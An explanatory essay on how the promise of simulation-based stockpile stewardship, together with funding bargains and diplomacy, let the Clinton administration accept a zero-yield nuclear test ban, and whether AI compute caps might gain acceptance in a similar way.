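# How simulation-based stockpile stewardship let the United States accept a nuclear test ban, and whether AI compute caps could work the same way

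## What the test ban forbids, what stewardship does, and the claim to be tested

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would ban all nuclear explosions, for any purpose. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and President Bill Clinton signed it for the United States two weeks later, on the day it opened for signature. The treaty has never entered into force, but the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. It maintains its arsenal through computer simulation, laboratory experiments, inspection and refurbishment, a programme officials call stockpile stewardship.

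One explanation for the American decision to give up test explosions is that stewardship would serve enough of the same purposes. If so, the companies and countries that lead in artificial intelligence might similarly accept a limit on computing power, provided better algorithms let them keep advancing under it.

### Why states exploded nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, which splits heavy atoms such as plutonium, and from fusion, which joins light ones such as hydrogen. An atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. When each round of splitting sets off another at least as large, the chain reaction sustains itself, and in a weapon it grows almost instantly into an explosion. A weapon's "yield" is the energy it releases, measured as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb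 had a tenth of the force of a 150-kiloton explosion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016).

A modern thermonuclear weapon has two stages. The first, the primary, is a fission device in which conventional explosive squeezes a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Designers increase its power by "boosting", in which a little hydrogen gas fuses inside the core and supplies extra neutrons. Energy from the primary then sets off the second stage, the secondary, which contains fusion fuel. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, the United States demonstrated this design in 1952 with a test of ten megatons, equivalent to ten million tons of TNT.

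These weapons change in storage. Half of the tritium, the rare form of hydrogen used in boosting, decays every 12.3 years, so the weapons' owners must replenish it every few years. Other materials age too. A warhead built decades ago might therefore no longer work, and exploding one is the most direct way to find out.

But that was only one of the reasons for testing. The Department of Energy (2015), which runs the US weapons laboratories, describes a continual Cold War cycle of designing a weapon, exploding it, and applying the lessons to the next design. The United States produced about 70,000 warheads this way and deployed more than 70 types. The department says most US tests dealt with design concepts, physics, and engineering details such as safety and the effects of radiation. A country that wants new kinds of weapon therefore has more to lose from a test ban than one that only wants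 to keep the weapons it has.

### What the treaty bans and what it allows

Earlier treaties restricted testing without ending it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but states could still test underground. A 1974 treaty limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The CTBT would ban the tests that these treaties still allowed. Article I, printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids each party to test a nuclear weapon by exploding it, or to set off "any other nuclear explosion". That phrase covers explosions for civil purposes such as excavation, which China wanted the treaty to permit for much of the negotiation before it eventually gave way.

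The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion in technical terms. The United States decided at the outset not to seek a definition because it expected that to cause trouble, according to the government's article-by-article analysis, available online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. The strict reading of the ban comes instead from the negotiating record and from a proposal Clinton made in August 1995, as the Arms Control Association explains. Under this reading, which diplomats call "zero yield," no test may produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small.

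The treaty allows subcritical experiments, in which scientists use high explosive to shock or compress nuclear material but the chain reaction dies out. Hydronuclear experiments go slightly further and produce a nuclear yield below about four pounds of TNT. The zero-yield standard rules them out, even though such a yield is tiny beside that of any usable weapon. US officials have accused Russia of violating this standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

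The Federation of American Scientists copy of the US analysis lists many activities that the treaty still permits: computer modelling, experiments that use lasers or particle beams to trigger fusion in tiny fuel pellets, studies of how plutonium and explosives behave, and subcritical experiments. The United States also reads the treaty as permitting the design, development and production of nuclear weapons. On this reading, a state could build an entirely new warhead as long as it never exploded one. It could also prepare a test site. Negotiators rejected a proposal to ban preparations, partly because they could not easily define or verify them. The United States also objected because it wanted to keep the ability to resume testing if it ever left the treaty.

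The treaty has unlimited duration, but Article IX lets a party withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Clinton attached six conditions, called the Safeguards, when he accepted the ban. Under the last one, the president would be prepared to withdraw and test if his advisers could no longer vouch for a weapon type critical to deterrence.

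### Who has joined

The treaty will enter into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. These states were all members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, took part in its 1996 session, and appeared on international lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. Any one of them can therefore block the treaty from taking effect, including India, which refused it from the start.

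By March 2026, 187 states had signed, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies records. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 was the 179th, according to a release from the treaty's organisation carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). Among the 44, however, nine ratifications are missing, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the holdouts:

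| Position in late 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Signed, never ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Ratified, then revoked in 2023 | Russia |

In 2016 the Congressional Research Service counted 36 of the 44 required ratifications. Russia has since withdrawn its ratification, leaving 35. The Trump administration has said it will not ask the Senate to approve the treaty (Arms Control Association, 2025).

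Until the treaty enters into force, restraint depends largely on each government's own promises. The United States has promised a moratorium, but its legal basis is weak. A 1992 law barred US tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date, and several have. The treaty's worldwide monitoring network already operates provisionally, with 307 certified facilities, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

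### Stockpile stewardship

Congress established the stewardship programme in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1994, to sustain the nuclear arsenal without explosive testing. The Department of Energy describes the basic idea as breaking a weapon's operation into a sequence of steps, studying each step with models and experiments, and then joining the steps in large simulations. Technicians also inspect weapons from the stockpile and replace or refurbish parts. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the military commander responsible for nuclear forces assess whether the weapons remain safe and reliable, a process that officials in 1995 called certification. Stewardship is thus an unrestricted activity that partly replaces a restricted one, testing. How far it can do so is a technical question, and people with access to the same classified evidence have disagreed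 about it.

### Compute, algorithms and caps

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on examples, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP. More training compute generally produces a more capable model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as researchers find better training methods.

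A compute cap is a legal limit on computing power. It could restrict how much is used to train a single model, or how much anyone may hold in one place.

A cap on AI compute would work much like petrol rationing. Suppose a government allows every driver forty litres a week. The ration limits fuel but does not directly limit distance, so a driver who switches to a car that goes twice as far on a litre can travel twice as far on the same ration. Fuel stands for compute, distance for capability, and distance per litre for algorithmic efficiency. The analogy leaves out that AI researchers often find more efficient methods by running experiments, which also need compute, so a strict enough cap might slow gains in efficiency too.

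### The causal claim

The first, historical half of the claim is that stewardship made the test ban acceptable to the US government. This is too broad, because stewardship did not win over enough senators. Clinton signed the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, when approval needed two thirds. The claim worth testing is that stewardship led the Clinton administration to accept a permanent zero-yield ban, and perhaps that it has helped later presidents go without tests.

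"Made acceptable" could still mean several things. The most demanding is that without stewardship, the administration would have refused the ban or insisted on keeping small tests. Records of officials withholding their agreement until the laboratories gave assurances would support this. An earlier failure also supports it to a degree. The Congressional Research Service writes that President Jimmy Carter came close to a comprehensive ban in the late 1970s but pulled back, bowing to arguments that the United States needed tests to keep existing weapons reliable and to develop new ones. Carter had no stewardship programme to answer the first argument. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of stewardship, because by the 1990s the Cold War had ended and demand for improved warheads had fallen.

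The United States stopped testing in 1992, before the stewardship programme existed, which is some evidence that the programme wasn't necessary for accepting a test ban. This evidence is limited because a president can end a moratorium much more easily than a treaty of unlimited duration, and so might reasonably want more assurance before agreeing to the treaty.

Stewardship could also have contributed by making agreement more likely or earlier, or the ban stricter, even if other reasons were enough by themselves. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say the United States turned away from testing because it wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that this was easier because the military did not require new designs. In their account, the Energy Department set up stewardship in response to these developments. Even if the programme came after the decision,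 as this account suggests, the government could have acted on the promise of it before it delivered anything. Clinton cited such a promise from his laboratory directors in August 1995. Finding out how much that promise influenced the decision requires evidence from inside the administration.

A less flattering possibility is that the government funded stewardship to win support for the ban. The laboratories, the military and some members of Congress had reasons to oppose a ban, and a large programme of new machines and secure budgets could have won them over, whether or not it replaced what tests had provided. Signs of this would include bargaining over money, or support that depended on funding levels and little on technical results. If the laboratories had instead given their assurance only after working through the technical problems, with no budget at stake, this explanation would be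 weak. In practice the motives are hard to separate. A laboratory director may want a large laser both to answer questions about weapons and to keep good physicists employed.

None of these readings requires that stewardship already worked in 1995, and it could not have worked fully, because the computers it needed did not exist. The Department of Energy recalls estimates that the necessary simulations would take about 10,000 times the power of the fastest machines then available. The administration had a plan and a group of experts who believed in it. Whether the plan later succeeded bears mainly on why the moratorium lasted. The department's verdict that stewardship has been "successful beyond all expectations" calls for some caution, since it appears in an anniversary publication by the agency that runs the programme.

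Other countries' decisions also help test the claim. If a good substitute for testing makes a ban acceptable, states with strong simulation programmes and long test records should have been more willing to join than states without them. A country that joined with no substitute, or refused despite having one, would count against the claim as a general rule, although the claim might still hold for the United States.

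### The analogy

The second half of the claim is that AI leaders could accept a compute cap because algorithms would keep improving. No AI leader is under a binding cap, so nobody can observe how leaders behave under one. The analogy is therefore a conditional claim that, if one or more governments proposed a cap, expected algorithmic progress would make leaders more willing to agree to it.

For the claim to hold, algorithmic efficiency would have to keep rising under the cap. Measurements showing large gains at a fixed amount of compute would support that. Gains that appeared only in very large training runs, or that stopped once researchers had less compute for experiments, would count against it. The progress would also have to matter to the leaders. A company that is ahead because it owns the most chips might gain little from a cap if everyone had the same compute and better methods spread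 quickly to rivals. Leaders might also accept a cap for other reasons, such as fear of an accident or government pressure, in which case algorithmic progress would be at most a contributing cause.

The two substitutes also serve different purposes. Stewardship mainly keeps an existing arsenal working, and the test ban's preamble gives "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" as an aim. Algorithmic progress, the substitute under a compute cap, would keep AI systems improving. Faster improvement would make the cap easier for a leader in AI to accept, but less useful to anyone who wanted it to slow AI down.

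## How Washington decided, 1992 to 1996: documents and participants' accounts

The United States gave up test explosions in steps. Congress suspended them in 1992, President Clinton extended the suspension in July 1993, and in August 1995 he agreed to seek a permanent treaty that would forbid even the smallest nuclear explosion. Between July 1993 and August 1995, stockpile stewardship went from little more than an idea to a funded programme, though officials expected to need another decade to complete it.

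Documents from the time include a 1993 memorandum to Clinton, his 1995 letter to Russian President Boris Yeltsin, and the statements and press briefing that announced the zero-yield decision. Evidence of what people said in private meetings comes mostly from participants who described them later and had a stake in how the story was told. The three most useful accounts are from Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who argued against further tests; Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory; and Victor Reis, who ran the stewardship programme at the Department of Energy.

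### The 1992 law

Russia had already suspended its tests when France announced a halt in April 1992. According to Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), the French announcement helped Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, recruit 53 co-sponsors for an American moratorium. Johnson coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign until 1992 and later reported on the treaty talks from Geneva.

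President George H. W. Bush opposed the moratorium, but Hatfield and two Democratic senators, James Exon and George Mitchell, attached it to a spending bill that also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a physics project in Texas. Bush needed to win Texas in the November election, according to von Hippel's *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (1995). He could not veto the moratorium alone, so he signed the bill. The Senate had first adopted the amendment by 68 votes to 26, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992). Johnson reports a vote of 55 to 40 for the version produced by further bargaining in September.

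The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment stopped US tests for nine months. It then allowed at most 15 more before a conditional ban took effect in September 1996. Up to three of those tests could be for Britain, which had no test site of its own.

Congress also restricted what the 15 tests could be for. A safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. A reliability test required the president to certify that it was vital to national security. These conditions made tests harder to justify, but the law included no plan for doing without tests. Johnson writes that Bush did nothing to prepare the laboratories for a ban, and few people expected the moratorium to last.

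### O'Leary's review

Clinton had supported a test ban as a candidate, but when he took office in January 1993, officials were discussing how to use the 15 tests that the law still allowed. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, ordered a review in February. The National Security Council coordinates foreign and defence policy in the White House. According to von Hippel's 1995 account, it worked mostly with the laboratories and the Pentagon and prepared a decision in favour of all 15 tests. Most of the national security agencies also wanted the future treaty to allow explosions of up to one kiloton. Someone leaked that proposal to *The Washington Post*, the senators behind the 1992 law sent Clinton a sternly worded letter, and the administration dropped the idea.

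Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, also had to approve the tests. She was a lawyer and former utility executive with no background in nuclear weapons. Von Hippel (2019) recalls in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* that she was asked to approve six tests for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of US weapons, while the third laboratory, Sandia, is responsible for the electronics. O'Leary astonished her staff by refusing to sign until she understood the issues, and in May she heard arguments from both sides.

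The laboratories wanted the tests for several purposes. A Livermore official who presented the list later told von Hippel that it included a "stockpile confidence" test for each type of weapon, tests to widen the margin by which warheads worked, and tests to fill gaps in knowledge of basic physics. The list also included tests of submarine warheads with insensitive high explosive, which is less likely to detonate in an accident.

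Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, doubted the technical case for testing. The insensitive explosive was the only new safety feature on offer, and the Navy had already refused it, partly because it could make the warheads larger and heavier. The laboratories did not seem to have a specific worry about any weapon's reliability. Other advisers gave political reasons for testing. The physicist Sidney Drell thought the government needed to carry out the tests to win the laboratory directors' support for a treaty, and that their support would help get it through the Senate.

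O'Leary concluded that the weapons did not need the tests and told the president's other senior advisers so. Accounts of their positions differ. Von Hippel heard that the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, all opposed her. Johnson wrote that the chairman, Colin Powell, was undecided and that the deputy head of the arms control agency sided with O'Leary. Neither von Hippel nor Johnson was present at the discussions, and the documents that might settle the matter are hard to obtain. According to the Clinton Library's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*, a guide to about 4,000 pages of files on the 1993 review, many related records remain closed for national security reasons.

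Campaigners were meanwhile pressing Clinton to keep the moratorium. They publicised a poll in which 72 per cent of Americans agreed with them, and helped sympathetic senators organise almost 200 letters from members of Congress.

On 3 July 1993 Clinton announced that he was extending the moratorium. He said that further tests could help the country prepare for a ban and bring some improvements in safety and reliability. But he judged that the harm would outweigh these benefits, because testing would undercut US efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and ensure that other countries resumed testing. If another nation broke the moratorium, he said, he would direct the Energy Department to prepare for tests.

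Clinton argued that the existing weapons were sound and that testing would do diplomatic harm. His argument did not depend on a new way of maintaining them. The stewardship programme took shape over the following months, and by the autumn officials were using it to defend the moratorium. China was then preparing to test, which raised the question of whether Clinton would act on his warning. In the Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993), dated 17 September, O'Leary urged him not to respond in kind. She wrote that "over the past few months" the laboratories had become convinced that stewardship, "currently under development", was the most effective way to maintain the arsenal under a test ban. She argued that preparing for tests would delay it.

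That memorandum dates from the time, though O'Leary had reason to present the laboratories as more united than they were. Her main arguments were again diplomatic. She wanted to protect the coming negotiations and feared that a US test would lead the other nuclear powers to test too. The United States did not resume testing after China tested on 5 October.

### Money for not testing

Von Hippel, one of the participants, recalls that the laboratories' change of mind depended on funding. Once O'Leary was plainly unconvinced by the case for 15 tests, he says, Al Narath, the director of Sandia, told her in effect that the laboratories could see it her way if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

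Von Hippel published this 26 years later and said he was paraphrasing from memory. His 1995 account supports the substance. He wrote then that "no decision comes without its price" and that the same meeting had produced the seeds of the stewardship programme, which was meant to preserve the laboratories' competence and funding. But both accounts come from one witness, who had opposed the laboratories on testing. Narath was also not the director with the most at stake, because Sandia does not design the nuclear explosives.

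Reis gives a similar but milder account. He took charge of the department's weapons programmes in August 1993, after Clinton had extended the moratorium, and asked each laboratory to send a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist to a frank meeting away from the office. He told them they were unlikely to build or test any more weapons. *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020), an interview published by Los Alamos, quotes him as saying that the laboratories were sceptical at first but "willing to give it their best shot if resources were available".

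The resources soon arrived. Von Hippel joined the White House science office in September 1993 and found Robert Bell of the National Security Council enforcing a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme. Bell's instructions to the budget office were that the laboratories should have great freedom in spending it. The three directors each specified investments that they considered essential to their support for a treaty:

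- Los Alamos asked for a facility to take X-ray films of test implosions from two directions.
- Livermore's largest project was the National Ignition Facility, a laser installation that cost $3.5 billion.
- Sandia asked for a complex for research on very small electronic and mechanical systems.

Von Hippel learned of the Los Alamos and Sandia requests from another physicist, Richard Garwin, in 2019. The budget figures he assembled are consistent with this account, since the post-Cold War decline in weapons spending stopped in 1995. Livermore had particular reason to be pleased, because the laser helped justify keeping the laboratory going when some officials thought the country no longer needed two laboratories to design weapons.

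Leo Florick (1996) drew a harsher conclusion from this in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments*. He put the cost of stewardship at $70 billion over 20 years and suggested that a sceptic might see it as a way for Energy Department scientists to get expensive new equipment. Florick was an Air Force officer who had advised the Pentagon on nuclear weapons, and he wanted the treaty to allow small tests. He also pointed out that an official commission had recommended moving Livermore's weapons work elsewhere, and wondered, without offering direct evidence, whether the government spared the laboratory to compensate northern California for military base closures.

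Hecker also gave a technical reason for spending the money early. In an interview with the historian Richard Rhodes after Clinton had left office, he said that confidence in the weapons rested on the people who had designed and tested them, and would be lost as they retired or died. The plan was to build new tools while these people could still check the results, so that the tools would be ready when no one with test experience was left. He hoped this would keep confidence above an acceptable level, though he didn't think it could ever restore the confidence that tests had given.

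### Omaha and the general's question

The moratorium left open what a permanent treaty would allow. For the first 18 months of negotiations in Geneva, the United States proposed to ban every test except hydronuclear experiments, whose yield was limited to the equivalent of about four pounds of TNT. Von Hippel accepted part of the blame for that exception, because he had suggested in the 1993 meetings that these experiments replace some of the larger tests. By early 1995 he thought this had been a mistake, because it invited other countries to ask for bigger exceptions.

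In the spring of 1995 officials reopened the question at a classified meeting in Omaha, where Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, is based. Hecker calls the meeting the "Confidence Conference". The three laboratory directors, Energy Department leaders and senior Navy and Air Force officers discussed what they could learn from tests of different sizes so they could advise Clinton on the treaty.

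The laboratories thought they could do most of what the existing arsenal required with tests of up to one kiloton, because past tests would let them extrapolate to higher yields. They would lose some of this ability at a limit of 500 tons and more at 100 tons. Even at four pounds they could learn some important things about safety, though Los Alamos valued these experiments more than Livermore did. Hecker says that most of those present favoured a limit of a few hundred tons, which would improve confidence in the weapons without allowing new designs, but O'Leary did not support it.

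The Defense Department settled on 500 tons. Bell explained its reasoning in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), on the day of Clinton's announcement. He said all the agencies agreed that the country would need no tests once stewardship was fully running, in about ten years, but they worried about what might happen before then. If a fault in a critical weapon forced engineers to rework the entire design, they would want to test the result at least up to the point where boosting begins, which required about 500 tons. The Pentagon was asking for permission to test in that event and had no tests planned.

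General John Shalikashvili, who had succeeded Powell as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then had to decide what to recommend. Reis says he suggested that the general ask the laboratory directors face to face. The directors went to the Pentagon that summer. According to Hecker, Shalikashvili asked whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing weapons safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not honestly say yes, but immediately added that he could not promise the weapons would remain so without tests.

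Reis remembers suggesting a different question, whether the directors thought they could maintain the stockpile without testing. The difference matters because "I don't know" leaves room for a ban when the question is whether tests are indispensable, but is much less reassuring when the question is whether the laboratories can manage without them.

Hecker believes that Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the directors had called it necessary. In June or July 1995, Hecker testified to Congress that testing was the easiest and best way to keep weapons safe and reliable, and that policymakers had to weigh this against what they would lose by testing.

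Annual certification grew out of the same conversation. Until then, a laboratory director had certified a weapon once, when it entered the stockpile. Hecker worried that a successor might lose confidence in a weapon five or ten years later and have to go to the president, unasked, to say that the country must either retire it or test it. Hecker thinks Shalikashvili provided the solution, which was to ask the directors every year. Reis also credits Shalikashvili, though he and Hecker were both speaking years afterwards.

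### The announcement of 11 August 1995

In the first week of August, Hecker recalls, Reis and Charles Curtis, a senior Energy Department official, telephoned to say that the decision was zero yield and to ask for his support. Hecker told them that he would accept the president's decision but did not want anyone to describe him as a proponent of the treaty. Curtis also asked him to endorse a sentence in which Clinton would cite assurances from the laboratory directors. Hecker agreed on the condition that the strategy include a set of safeguards then under discussion.

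In his written *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) said that O'Leary and the directors had assured him that "we can meet the challenge of maintaining our nuclear deterrent" through stewardship, without testing. He said he had ordered the programme "almost 2 years ago", which places the order after the July 1993 moratorium decision. He acknowledged that the programme might fall short, though he considered this unlikely, and set out what would happen if it did.

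Hecker's condition was met in full. In Clinton (1995), in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, the president called the Safeguards "a central part of this decision". The official wording is in the International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, a State Department fact sheet. In shorter form, the United States would enter the treaty on these conditions:

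- Safeguard A: it would run a stewardship programme, including a broad range of experiments, to maintain high confidence in the active stockpile.
- Safeguard B: it would maintain modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes that could attract and keep scientists.
- Safeguard C: it would keep the basic ability to resume testing if the treaty ceased to bind it.
- Safeguard D: it would continue research to improve monitoring of the treaty.
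- Safeguard E: it would keep developing its ability to gather intelligence on nuclear weapons programmes around the world.
- Safeguard F: the president, in consultation with Congress, would be prepared to withdraw and test if the secretaries of defence and energy reported that they could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type critical to deterrence.

Clinton ordered the yearly certification on the same day. It could trigger Safeguard F, because it required someone to ask each year whether confidence in the weapons remained high.

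Safeguard F was also the administration's answer to the Pentagon. Bell explained that negotiators had little prospect of getting other countries to accept 500-ton tests, so the president would deal with the same emergency by leaving the treaty. Hecker thought the right to withdraw would be exceedingly difficult to use in practice, and he took the decision to mean the end of testing.

Reports differed over whether Clinton had overruled the military. Bell told reporters that the agencies' recommendation was unanimous and that nobody had overruled anyone. In the next day's *Independent*, Rupert Cornwell's *US backs end to nuclear testing* (1995) said that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers. Cornwell thought a new report to the Energy Department by outside experts had decided the matter. According to Florick, the State and Defense Departments and the laboratories favoured low-yield tests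 during the final rounds of debate, but the Energy Department's headquarters rejected the laboratories' view. These accounts are compatible if the Pentagon preferred small tests but agreed to zero yield once the Safeguards were on offer.

### Other reasons for the decision

Clinton said he wanted a test ban for the sake of non-proliferation, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records, show that American officials had linked a test ban to this goal since the 1950s, though the deadline changed in 1995.

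The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits most countries to do without nuclear weapons. At a conference in May 1995, its members extended it indefinitely and called for a test ban no later than 1996. In a letter to Yeltsin of 11 August, held in the Clinton Library's declassified file *CTB, October-December 1995* (1995), Clinton warned that missing the deadline could undermine the treaty they had just extended. Russia wanted to permit yields of up to ten tons, and Clinton argued that countries without nuclear weapons would see such an exception as discriminatory and refuse to sign. Other governments had objected that even the American four-pound limit would favour the United States, and zero yield removed that complaint by applying the same rule to everyone.

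Stewardship appears near the end of this letter as one of the conditions of US entry. The letter is good evidence of why Clinton preferred a zero-yield limit to a four-pound one, but weaker evidence of how much stewardship mattered, because a president asking a rival to give up tests has little reason to dwell on how he satisfied his own generals.

The 1992 law also strongly influenced the decision. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022), the former energy secretary calls it the foundation for the treaty. The law set the September 1996 date and put the burden of persuasion on anyone who wanted to test. It still constrained the administration in June 1996, when a White House official told senators in a letter printed in the Congressional Record that the government would need "legislative relief" to carry out any necessary tests. Refusing the treaty would therefore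 not have freed the government to test. But Congress could repeal the law, and the Republicans who won control in November 1994 were less friendly to a ban than the Democrats who had passed the moratorium.

The United States also had less use for tests than before because it planned no new types of warhead, as Bell confirmed in August 1995. It had already conducted more than 1,030 tests, more than all other countries combined, according to The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*. Florick thought this probably left the country better placed than any other nuclear power to stop testing, with the soundest stockpile and the best computer models.

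Some foreign diplomats suspected that this lead was the real motive. Early in 1995 Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who had chaired the test-ban talks the year before, complained in remarks quoted by Johnson that advanced countries gave up a weapon once they could do without it and then banned it for everyone else. Looking back, Hecker thought the treaty's main effect was to freeze China's weapons programme, whose scientists had much more to learn from tests than their American or Russian counterparts did. The statement, the briefing and the letter to Yeltsin do not give the American lead as a reason, but governments rarely state such motives openly. The lead also can't be fully separated from stewardship, because the laboratories relied on their past tests to judge what they could learn without new ones.

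France's formal announcement came too late to have shaped most of the American debate. France told the Geneva conference on 10 August that it would accept a complete ban after one last series of tests, and Clinton made his announcement the next day. Bell said that the American agencies had been working on the decision since late May, after waiting to see who would become president of France, and Hecker remembers hearing the outcome in the first week of August. Bell also said, however, that Clinton decided on the evening of the 10th, which would leave room for French influence at the last moment. France's new president, Jacques Chirac, had already hinted at the change in July. American officials probably took the French position into account, and it made zero yield easier to negotiate.

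Johnson gives public pressure more weight than the officials do. In less than two months of 1995, grass-roots groups collected more than 35,000 letters and messages, and 137 members of Congress signed letters calling for zero yield. Johnson had campaigned for a ban for years and may overrate the influence of this pressure. The officials may also have preferred to credit their own deliberations.

### Reason, permission or price

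Clinton extended the moratorium before the stewardship programme existed, and he and O'Leary justified the policy mainly by its effect on other countries. Stewardship was therefore not why he wanted a test ban.

There is better evidence that stewardship let Clinton accept a test ban. On the day of the announcement, he cited the laboratory directors' assurance, and Bell reported agreement across the government that tests would be unnecessary once the programme was complete. Hecker and Reis both recall Shalikashvili consulting the directors before he advised the president. If Hecker is right about how Shalikashvili would have responded to a different answer, the directors had something close to a veto over the military's support.

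It is less clear that they had a veto over Clinton. By von Hippel's account, he had sided with O'Leary in 1993 against most of his senior security advisers, and he might have done so again. But a permanent treaty needed the Senate's approval, and a president would have struggled to argue for it if the people responsible for the weapons said they could not maintain them.

Stewardship was only part of what allowed the United States to accept the ban. The laboratory directors were vouching for a plan that would take about ten years to complete. In the meantime, the government was relying on weapons it believed were sound, designers who had not yet retired, and the right to withdraw. That right, set out in Safeguard F, directly replaced the 500-ton tests the Pentagon had wanted, and stewardship was meant to make using it unnecessary.

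Narath's remark, the budget floor and the directors' lists of facilities also suggest that the laboratories' support for the ban was part of a bargain over funding and facilities. Johnson describes the Safeguards as a trade-off, similar to the assurances that the laboratories and the Pentagon had extracted from President Kennedy over the 1963 treaty. The bargaining continued after the decision. Hecker recalls that Reis reasoned that politicians who wanted both a test ban and dependable bombs would have to pay for them, and took the directors to Congress and the White House budget office to make that case.

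The money helped secure the laboratories' cooperation once the president had decided against them, but it did not change their technical opinion. The budget floor was already in place when most of the people at Omaha favoured tests of a few hundred tons, and when Hecker told Congress that testing was the best method. Hecker had a professional reason to cooperate in return for the money. He thought a laboratory that did little except set off an occasional bomb would lose its best scientists, and he preferred a vigorous stewardship programme with no tests to a few tests a year without one.

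The timing also limits how much stewardship can explain. Clinton had been funding the programme for well over a year when his negotiators were still insisting on hydronuclear experiments. The programme changed little between the spring and August of 1995, but the diplomatic situation changed because governments had set a 1996 deadline and several rejected the four-pound exception. Stewardship therefore helps to explain how the Pentagon and the laboratories could accept a permanent ban, but the choice of zero over four pounds owed more to the negotiations in Geneva.

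## How a warhead is assessed without exploding it

Under the plan that the laboratory directors endorsed in 1995, technicians take sample weapons apart each year and look for defects. If they find one, scientists use experiments and computer simulations to judge whether it would change how the weapon performs. If it would, engineers replace the part. Reis (1997), in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs*, compared this to taking a car to the mechanic. Unlike a mechanic, who can start the engine to check a repair, the laboratories cannot detonate the warhead.

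Engineers can still test most parts of a warhead under a test ban, including fuses, firing circuits and parachutes. According to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, published in 2002, a typical US weapon has about 6,000 components, and a ban restricts only what engineers can do with the "nuclear subsystem", meaning the primary, the secondary and the parts that go with them. When engineers calculate a warhead's reliability, they assume that the nuclear subsystem will work if the parts that trigger and supply it work. Past tests and precise manufacture justify that assumption for a new weapon, and much of the scientific work of stewardship is checking that it still holds as the weapon ages.

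### Inspecting a sample

At the time of the National Academies study, the laboratories withdrew 21 or 22 warheads of each type at random every two years. They chose this number to have a 90 per cent chance of finding any flaw that affected at least a tenth of that type. If one warhead in ten has a flaw, the chance of picking 22 sound ones in a row is 0.9 to the power of 22, or about 0.1. But if only one in a hundred had the flaw, inspectors would miss it about 80 per cent of the time.

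Technicians dismantle all the sampled weapons, and each year they cut up the nuclear components of one weapon of each type. They run functional tests on the non-nuclear parts from about 70 per cent of the sample. They rebuild the rest with instruments or inert materials in place of the nuclear parts, and the military drops or launches them as it would a real weapon.

The laboratories already relied on inspection to find defects when the United States was still testing. In the last decade of testing, they exploded about one weapon of a stockpile type each year, but all except two of these were newly built. The National Academies point out that there were always too few tests to measure reliability statistically, and that nobody ever saw a need to explode old weapons regularly to check on them. Stewardship therefore had to replace tests as a way of learning what a defect would do and of showing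 that the designers' understanding was right, but not as a way of finding defects.

### Measuring how plutonium ages

Scientists worried most about the pit, the plutonium core of the primary. Plutonium is radioactive, and as its atoms decay they damage the surrounding metal and leave helium inside it. When stewardship began, people had been making plutonium metal for barely 50 years, so nobody had seen how it aged over longer periods. The United States had also closed its pit factory at Rocky Flats, Colorado, so replacing all the pits would have been very hard.

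*The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes how Los Alamos and Livermore studied the aging of plutonium. Researchers examined old plutonium from the stockpile and modelled the damage that decay causes. They also made plutonium that aged faster by mixing in plutonium-238, which decays more quickly. These samples show how plutonium normally ages only if fast damage has the same effects as slow damage, which is one reason to compare the results with naturally aged metal.

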